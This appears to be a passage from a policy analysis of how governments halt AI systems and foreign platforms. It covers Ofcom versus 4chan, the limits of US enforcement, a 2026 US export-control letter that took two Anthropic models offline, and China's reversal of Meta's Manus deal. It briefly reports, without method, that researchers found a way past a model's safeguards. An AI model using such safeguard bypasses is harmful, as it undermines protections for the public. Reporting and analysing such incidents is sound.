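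A prosecution would mostly affect managers who travel to Europe, because the United States would be unlikely to extradite them for something that is probably not a crime there. Avoiding Europe might be a mild inconvenience for the head of a company with only American customers, but a much greater one for an AI executive who raises money in London or recruits researchers in Zurich. If Britain threatened individuals with prosecution, the host state could do the same to British officials or executives. And in an emergency, a regulator could not wait for a director to travel to Europe.

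### Ofcom's fines against 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites where users share content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, and to protect children. It covers a foreign site that has many British users or targets the British market. It can also cover a site that people in Britain can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The Oxford clause on AI is similar to this last test, but it would apply even if nobody in Britain could use the system.

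4chan lets people post anonymously and has a reputation for extreme material. It has more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7 per cent of them British. In spring 2025 Ofcom demanded its risk assessment and figures for its worldwide revenue. The company did not supply them, and on 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each further day it failed to respond. Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the regulator capped the daily penalty at sixty days, so the daily charges stopped at £6,000.

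4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, wrote back that the decision would "make excellent bedding for my pet hamster", according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly because it had no effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan has refused to pay.

These sums are small for a law that allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the amount probably made little difference, because a company that expects never to pay has no reason to care how big the fine is. Clearview ignored penalties more than a hundred times larger.

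Other sites have also left fines unpaid. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the act since March 2025. According to a report of the hearing quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running as before.

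However, the unpaid fines make the law look weaker than it is, because regulators mostly fine companies that have already refused to cooperate. Byrne reports in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused. He represents all four and campaigns against what he calls foreign censorship, so he has little reason to exaggerate how many companies comply. The platforms that did not refuse may have done little more than answer a letter, though. Companies with large businesses in Britain also tend to fight in British courts instead of ignoring the regulator. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

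The leading American AI developers resemble Meta more than they resemble 4chan. A small laboratory with no foreign business, or a group that earns nothing from the open-weight models it publishes, might react more like Clearview and 4chan.

### Suing the regulator in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Britain's Online Safety Act could not bind them and to bar Ofcom from enforcing it against them. They also wanted to stop Ofcom from emailing them demands without going through the US-UK treaty on legal assistance. According to Inside Global Tech, they claimed that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional rules on searches and due process.

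Ofcom replied that American courts could not hear the case. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States. The forums argued that the Act's exception for commercial activity applied. They pointed out that Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates. They also argued that only private parties can lawfully moderate online speech in America, so anyone who does it must be acting like a business.

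Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected this argument and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, because issuing fines under a statute is something governments do, however objectionable Americans may find the statute. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) quotes his explanation that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The forums could still contest the fines in Britain, or defend themselves in America if Ofcom tried to collect there.

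A federal appeals court took a similar approach in 2006. A French court had ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and Yahoo asked American judges to declare the order unenforceable. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question.

Because of the ruling, if Britain ordered an American developer to delay a model, the developer probably could not get an American court to forbid the order before the release date. But the regulator's immunity would not help Britain enforce the order. The British regulator and the American company are each fairly safe in their own country and have little to gain by going to court in the other's.

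Two bills before Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove immunity from foreign agencies that try to censor Americans and let the targets sue them. Byrne supports both. If either passed and courts treated AI models as speech, the British government might have to defend an emergency order in an American court and possibly pay damages. Ministers would then have another reason to hesitate in an emergency, when delay could be dangerous.

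### The First Amendment objection

Since Judge Contreras did not decide the constitutional question, an American AI developer could still raise it. Its argument would have three steps:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication and operation of the model.
2. American courts will not enforce a foreign order that offends the First Amendment.
3. The order therefore has no force in the United States.

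#### Are models speech?

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Developers can argue that they choose the training material and adjust the answers, so the output expresses their judgement, as a newspaper's selection of letters does. Readers also have a right to receive information. The counterargument is that nobody at the company decided to say the particular sentence the chatbot produced. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and the company invoked its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The federal judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the words were speech.

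Model weights are harder to classify. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Nobody reads a model's billions of numbers that way, but researchers do study and modify them, so publishing weights also shares knowledge.

Even if a model is speech, the government may be able to restrict what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at the program's function. An Illinois judge applied the same reasoning to Clearview in 2021, partly accepting its argument that the First Amendment protected its use of public photographs but still letting the state's biometric privacy law apply.

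A ban on a model that can plan attacks on a power grid also targets what the model does. The developer's best reply is that the ban is a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, and American courts are especially suspicious of such orders. They have occasionally allowed one, as in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

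The answer therefore depends on what the foreign regulator has ordered. An American court would almost certainly refuse to help Britain stop a chatbot from insulting ministers. It might accept a narrow, temporary order based on evidence that a model can disable power stations, because the American government could perhaps issue a similar order itself. Developers who say that "AI is speech" overstate how widely the objection applies.

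#### What American courts refuse to enforce

The law on enforcing foreign judgments in America is much better established. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment in *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*, because British law gave the writer less protection than the First Amendment did. Judge Contreras cited this case when he commented on what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect in America.

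In 2010 Congress wrote the principle into the SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. An American who has lost such a case abroad can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable. But the act covers only defamation, meaning false statements that damage someone's reputation. A developer resisting a foreign regulator's order to withdraw a dangerous model would have to rely on the general principle in *Matusevitch*.

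American courts can refuse to enforce foreign fines without relying on the First Amendment. They have long declined to enforce other countries' penal laws, and the Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. Ofcom's fines fit that description. Judge Contreras mentioned this rule, although neither side had raised it, and observed that it could help the forums even if the British law were compatible with the Constitution.

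An order to stop a release would not be much easier to enforce in the United States than a fine. The state laws under which American courts recognise foreign judgments mostly cover money judgments, and they exclude fines and penalties. A judge could choose to enforce a British stop order as a matter of comity, but nothing would oblige the judge to do so, let alone within five days.

Governments can make exceptions to the penal rule. Federal law already lets American courts enforce some foreign confiscation orders, for example against the proceeds of drug trafficking, when the Attorney General certifies that this is in the interest of justice. Congress could create a similar procedure for dangerous AI models. But the procedure would only work if the American government agreed with the British one, and in that case the American government could probably stop the developer directly.

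#### Force outside America

The conclusion is therefore mostly right, at least for fines. Britain should assume that American courts will not collect them, whether or not models count as speech. Dawes told Parliament that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to stop pursuing the money.

The American government may also discourage companies from complying voluntarily. Akinyemi and Leiu report in *4chan Challenges Ofcom's Jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* that the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against following foreign censorship rules and named the Online Safety Act as an example. An AI developer could face similar pressure over a British order, particularly if the administration saw it as an attack on American industry.

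But an order that cannot be enforced in America can still have consequences in Britain. The First Amendment does not stop a British court from instructing British companies, and a developer that wants to keep its British customers has to take those instructions into account.

### Orders to internet and payment companies

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, search engines to remove it from their results, or payment companies to stop serving it. The act also allows interim orders when the risk of harm is too serious to wait for an investigation to end. Ofcom does not need an American court for any of these orders. Even Byrne, who considers blocking a form of censorship, concedes that Britain "has the sovereign right to do that" to its own internet providers.

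Ofcom had not blocked 4chan by 20 October 2026, although Byrne thought it might try. Three of the fined sites, presumably including 4chan, were still running unchanged, which suggests that Ofcom had not used these orders effectively against any of them. The 4chan case therefore provides no result by which to judge the orders. Indonesia blocked Grok much faster, but its block did not depend on a long investigation.

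Ofcom may have had good reasons to wait. Katten says the dispute has already spread to diplomatic channels between Britain and the United States. Blocking a well-known American forum would make it worse, and users could easily avoid the block with a VPN. Byrne says 4chan has accepted the risk of being blocked as "a price worth paying".

Cutting off a company's payments could hurt it more than blocking its site, because a VPN does not restore the payments. According to Katten, Ofcom's lawyers pointed out that 4chan promotes its British audience to advertisers, so at least some of its income depends on British visitors. But an order to a payment company in London might cover only its British business, and American customers could continue to pay. Cutting off payments would work better against an AI company that sells subscriptions in Britain than against a forum that most people use for free.

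The threat of being shut out has had some effect by itself. Kiwi Farms blocked British users, and Ofcom then suspended its inquiry into the forum without issuing a fine. This was a reasonable outcome for Ofcom, since British children could no longer easily reach the site. Blocking British users would be enough for a dangerous AI model only if the danger came from users in Britain.

The delay is more worrying for an emergency power. Ofcom made its first demands of 4chan in spring 2025, and about eighteen months later the forum was still available in Britain. Some of the delay was due to ordinary fairness, because Ofcom gave the company time to answer and issued a provisional decision before its final one. Emergency legislation could shorten those steps, but a court would still need evidence, and internet and payment companies would need to know what to switch off. A regulator could save time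 by asking those companies beforehand how quickly they could carry out an order.

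## The American order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide in June 2026

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for every user in the world in less than five hours. Anthropic is an American company, so the order was not an example of the emergency power over foreign AI that the Oxford group wanted for Britain. The case is more useful for showing how quickly a government can act against a domestic developer. Ofcom, by contrast, spent about eighteen months trying to make the US-based 4chan obey it.

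### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software through Project Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody had objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

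On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

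The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

A second letter on 26 June relaxed the controls on Mythos but not on Fable. It exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June,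 and Fable returned worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic was then still negotiating to restore Mythos to its partners abroad.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in the meantime trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing capacity for government research. A licensing authority might ask for similar terms.

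### How an export rule came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of products and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing rules and a list of controlled items. It can move faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

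BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that public rules often follow. The June letter was new in scope because it covered every foreigner in the world instead of a few named buyers. Anthropic could still have applied for licences, but it had none that Friday evening, so the requirement worked as a ban.

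Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two legal grounds: a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground doesn't fit the order well, since most of the people cut off had no connection with those countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

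The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not count citizens and permanent residents as foreign. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a rule could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many of those engineers have since become citizens or permanent residents.

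### Whether remote use of a model is an export

When someone in Lisbon asks Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only its answer goes to Lisbon. Export law was written for things that leave the country, so the government needs to identify what has left. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The weights would be the easiest case, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's employees and almost none of its customers. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule that May.

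Another possibility is that the models' answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool. The user plainly receives those instructions. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop. Most chatbot conversations involve no such information. To ban them all on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous conversations from the rest.

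The letter restricted access itself. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology or source code stays where it is. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

The government's best reply is that someone can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by collecting enough of its answers and training a new model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is convincing for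 a user who wants help with a spreadsheet, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of questions in order to copy the model. However, the government could have aimed an order at those laboratories by name.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items, as Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its banking committee, where it remained in August. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department does not already have this power. That is a reasonable inference, although legislators sometimes write a law just to remove a doubt. Even if the bill had been law in June, the department would still have had to show that the model was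 a controlled item.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government on 23 June. Legion used Fable to run its own product and had employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The government lifted the controls a week later, so little of the order remained for the court to cancel.

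Doubts about the law did not delay compliance. Anthropic had respectable arguments that the Commerce Department had no power over remote access, but it obeyed the order the same evening.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration had imposed the export control reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. Sacks also accused Anthropic, which had itself warned the public about what Mythos could do, of putting a consumer product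 ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents the finding as minor. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the method worked in narrow circumstances, and that the software flaws it had revealed were simple, already known, and could be found with other companies' public models. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a general way past them.

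The two accounts are partly compatible. If officials demand a shutdown within 90 minutes and the company asks what the problem is, the officials may remember the question as a refusal, while the company remembers it as reasonable.

The evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the finding was. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted, but the government has not published any evidence against it. The government also let Fable return after Anthropic added a filter for one technique,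 which would have been a weak remedy if the model's most dangerous abilities had been exposed.

Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds a claim that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. If either was the real reason, Anthropic spent that Friday responding to a complaint that had not prompted the order.

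### Why the order worked within hours

The US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models unless it had a licence. The order took effect in about four hours and forty minutes. It needed cooperation only from Anthropic, not from any foreign government.

The US government had almost total leverage over Anthropic, because the company is based in San Francisco and its executives are subject to American law. Wilfully breaking export rules can bring heavy fines for a company and up to twenty years in prison for the people responsible. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long fight with the White House would have been expensive even if the company had eventually won in court.

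Anthropic lacked the protection that Clearview and 4chan had from foreign regulators, because it operated in the country that issued the order. The order affected people abroad only through what Anthropic did at home. A user in Milan could not have distinguished it from a worldwide emergency order, but the Commerce Department did not have to compel anyone in Italy.

Britain could have found the weakness first, since AISI had helped to test Fable. If Britain had then sent the letter instead, Anthropic might well have withdrawn the model from British users, but nothing would have obliged it to do the same in other countries. For that, a British minister would have had to ask the US government to act. The United States would have had a similar problem with a developer in China, apart from any pressure it could apply through its controls on chips.

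Other states, then, lack a developer they can compel. A better legal theory would not make up for that, since the American order worked even though its legal theory was doubtful.

This is encouraging for the part of the Oxford proposal that relies on foreign regulators. Even without a federal regime for halting AI systems, the American government stopped one in an evening with a law meant for other purposes. If British officials had convincing evidence against an American model, the quickest remedy would probably be to persuade the Commerce Department to send another such letter. But in June officials were responding to Amazon and other companies with direct access to the White House, and a British institute might not get the same attention.

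Export law is also an odd tool for stopping a dangerous model, because it covers only foreigners. The letter left American citizens free to use Fable, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, a similar order could cut off foreigners, including allied governments, while Americans keep access. That would do less to prevent an attack than a shutdown for everyone, and it would damage alliances more.

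### Objections to the process

Most of the criticism was about how the government had used its power, not whether it should have one. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. The essay also asked for protection against political favouritism. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, and said this order did not meet that standard.

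#### No published criteria

Nobody outside the government knew what would make a model too dangerous to export. Hoefer distinguishes two possible tests. Under an incremental test, a model is too dangerous if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability test, having the dangerous ability is enough, even if other tools provide it too. Anthropic's point about rival models is a strong defence under the incremental test but irrelevant under the capability test.

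Even the incremental test would not have settled the dispute, because the government and Anthropic were comparing different things. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos. The government was therefore comparing whole models, and Anthropic's was ahead. Anthropic was comparing what the reported technique produced, on which its model had no lead. A published rule would have had to specify which comparison to use.

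#### No hearing

Anthropic talked to officials for hours but had no formal opportunity to see and answer the evidence before the order took effect. The letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The defence of acting without a hearing is that a hearing takes time. Hoefer, who is otherwise critical, concedes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, warns against assuming that the company will be right again next time. Sooner or later, a developer is likely to insist that its model is safe and be badly wrong.

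These are good reasons to let a government act on incomplete evidence, but not to keep that evidence from the company. Amazon had shared its report with officials on Thursday night, so unless some of the information was secret, they could have attached the report to Friday's letter without delaying it. A hearing could have followed within a few days, with the models still offline. The June letter would not have satisfied the model clause for Britain, because officials did not send their evidence first and probably went further than necessary.

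#### Suspicion of favouritism

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court when the letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

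This looks bad, but it does not prove the order was revenge. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order three days after its own. The government could have answered much of the suspicion by publishing its reasons. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if safety measures can also serve as political leverage over industry, people should judge them by their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds.

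#### Changes since June

The main official channel is still voluntary. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, asked for a framework under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before releasing it. The draft reportedly said 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After June, however, the channel may not feel very voluntary. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

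Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. Under the proposal, the rating would depend on how much the method adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could learn it. Agreement on the first point might have prevented much of June's argument. But the government has no duty to follow the companies' scale.

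Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. That would be a clear improvement on private letters. Two House members introduced a Cloud Security Act on 26 June. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that foreign adversaries are misusing their services.

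BIS issued a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The licence applies to the hardware, so the rule does not need to treat remote use as an export. A second letter like the one in June would therefore face the same legal doubts.

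### The reaction abroad

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost that access within days. Allied organisations that were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also had to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that foreign businesses and government users had no warning and no claim for compensation under their contracts. Ordinary rules for dealing with unreliable suppliers did not help them either, because the supplier had stopped on its government's orders and not through any failure of its own.

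In response, French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that relies on foreign technology is one "that can be unplugged overnight". At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models.

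The US government had recently expressed the same fear about its own suppliers. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a presidential memorandum from the week before the order told American security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The order then had a similar effect on American allies by making Anthropic take two models offline worldwide.

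The day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model a day later, and Japan's Sakana promoted a product as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but an advanced model takes much longer than a day or two to train. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June.

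CEPA says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but there is little evidence yet of how many have left. The order is more likely to affect governments over the longer term. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

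Few countries can do the same with AI, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, such as negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models that a country can run itself. Froman thinks some governments may accept a worse model in exchange for control over it.

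Some of this damage was avoidable. Anthropic could not sort the general public by nationality, but it had chosen Mythos's users and knew who they were. Officials could have exempted allied cyber defenders by name in the first letter, much as they exempted American organisations in the second letter two weeks later. They could also have told allied governments what had happened and what would end the ban. Neither step would have delayed the shutdown of Fable.

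Britain would mainly risk its access to foreign models by giving such an order, whereas the United States risks its reputation as a supplier. It could take that risk in June partly because its allies had few good alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated use of the power to speed up the search for alternatives. If foreign customers switch to non-American models, the next American order will protect fewer people abroad, even if the danger is real.

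## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

The American government could stop Anthropic in an evening because the company was in San Francisco. China had attempted something harder six weeks earlier, on 27 April 2026, when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents based in Singapore. Neither company had its headquarters in China, but Manus was independent again by September. China had much stronger leverage than Ofcom had over 4chan, because two of Manus's founders were in Beijing and could not leave the country.

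### A company that had moved away

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. Manus's software lets other companies' language models browse the web, write code and finish long tasks with little supervision. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and in April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

The US Treasury then began looking into Benchmark's investment, because the United States restricts American funding of Chinese AI. In July 2025 Manus moved its core staff to Singapore and closed its operating company in China. *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, describes the move as a way to avoid the Treasury's inquiry. Manus also cut its Chinese workforce and dropped a planned project with Alibaba, as Han (2025) reported in *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. Critics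 call such relocations "Singapore washing".

Meta bought Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion. *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (Gao and Song, 2026) reports that the companies went from first contact to a signed deal in about ten days, and that Xiao was to become a vice-president at Meta. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China (Fortune, 2025).

On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would check whether the purchase complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that officials called Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing in March and barred both from travelling abroad. When reporters asked about the ban, a foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it.

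An office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, issued the order, a single sentence that prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and required the parties to undo it. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, China had never before used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to reverse a completed deal.

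### How much of the sale the parties have reversed

Cheng's *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (2026) explains that under the 2021 rules, the parties to a forbidden deal must give up the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the investment. Meta and Manus began by separating their operations. From the start of June, Manus staff could no longer use Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026) called this only a step towards reversing the purchase, since Meta still owned the company.

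Returning the shares was harder because somebody had to repay Meta. Manus's earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, had already received their money from the sale. The founders considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors and adding some of their own money. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG eventually bought the shares back for $2 billion, according to a source close to Manus quoted in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营* (2026).

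On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It deleted data that some users had generated since the day of the sale, and China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that those users could expect to lose access for about two days. On 1 September Manus said it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team. It then raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The reported valuation was about double Meta's price, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

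The separation therefore looks complete in practice, but its terms are less clear. In its September announcement, Manus did not name its new shareholders or explain how it had divided intellectual property with Meta. In August, Gao and Song noted that nobody had officially announced the price of the buy-back. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the *Financial Times* reported in mid-August that China planned to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. That report does not establish that he has left.

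Meta also cannot return what its engineers learned during the five months before the June separation. It has since released its own agent, Muse. There is no public evidence that Muse uses anything from Manus, but reversing a sale cannot prevent a buyer from using what it learned.

### Jurisdiction based on origin

China's order implies that China keeps jurisdiction over technology developed there, and over the people who developed it, after their company moves abroad. The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that China was focusing on the Chinese business behind the Singapore headquarters.

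Part of this claim is conventional. States often control exports of sensitive technology from their territory, and China could treat the transfer of Manus's code to Singapore as an export. According to the summary in Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), one Chinese lawyer thought Manus's methods for planning tasks, calling tools and improving memory might be on China's list of restricted technologies. The founders' Chinese nationality also gave China some authority over them wherever they lived.

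The counter-argument is that a sale between two foreign companies did not concern China. China's 2021 rules define foreign investment as direct or indirect investment inside China. By December 2025 Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and had closed its Chinese operating company. On this view, Meta was investing in Singapore, whose government could decide whether to object. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

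This objection is strong against the law China used but weaker against Chinese export controls. According to O'Melveny, export controls would not have let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but only after a long review, with evidence of harm to competition and published reasons. China therefore had its best claim to jurisdiction under export controls, but the remedy it wanted was available under the law it used. The planning agency gave no reasons for its order, so it did not have to explain this mismatch.

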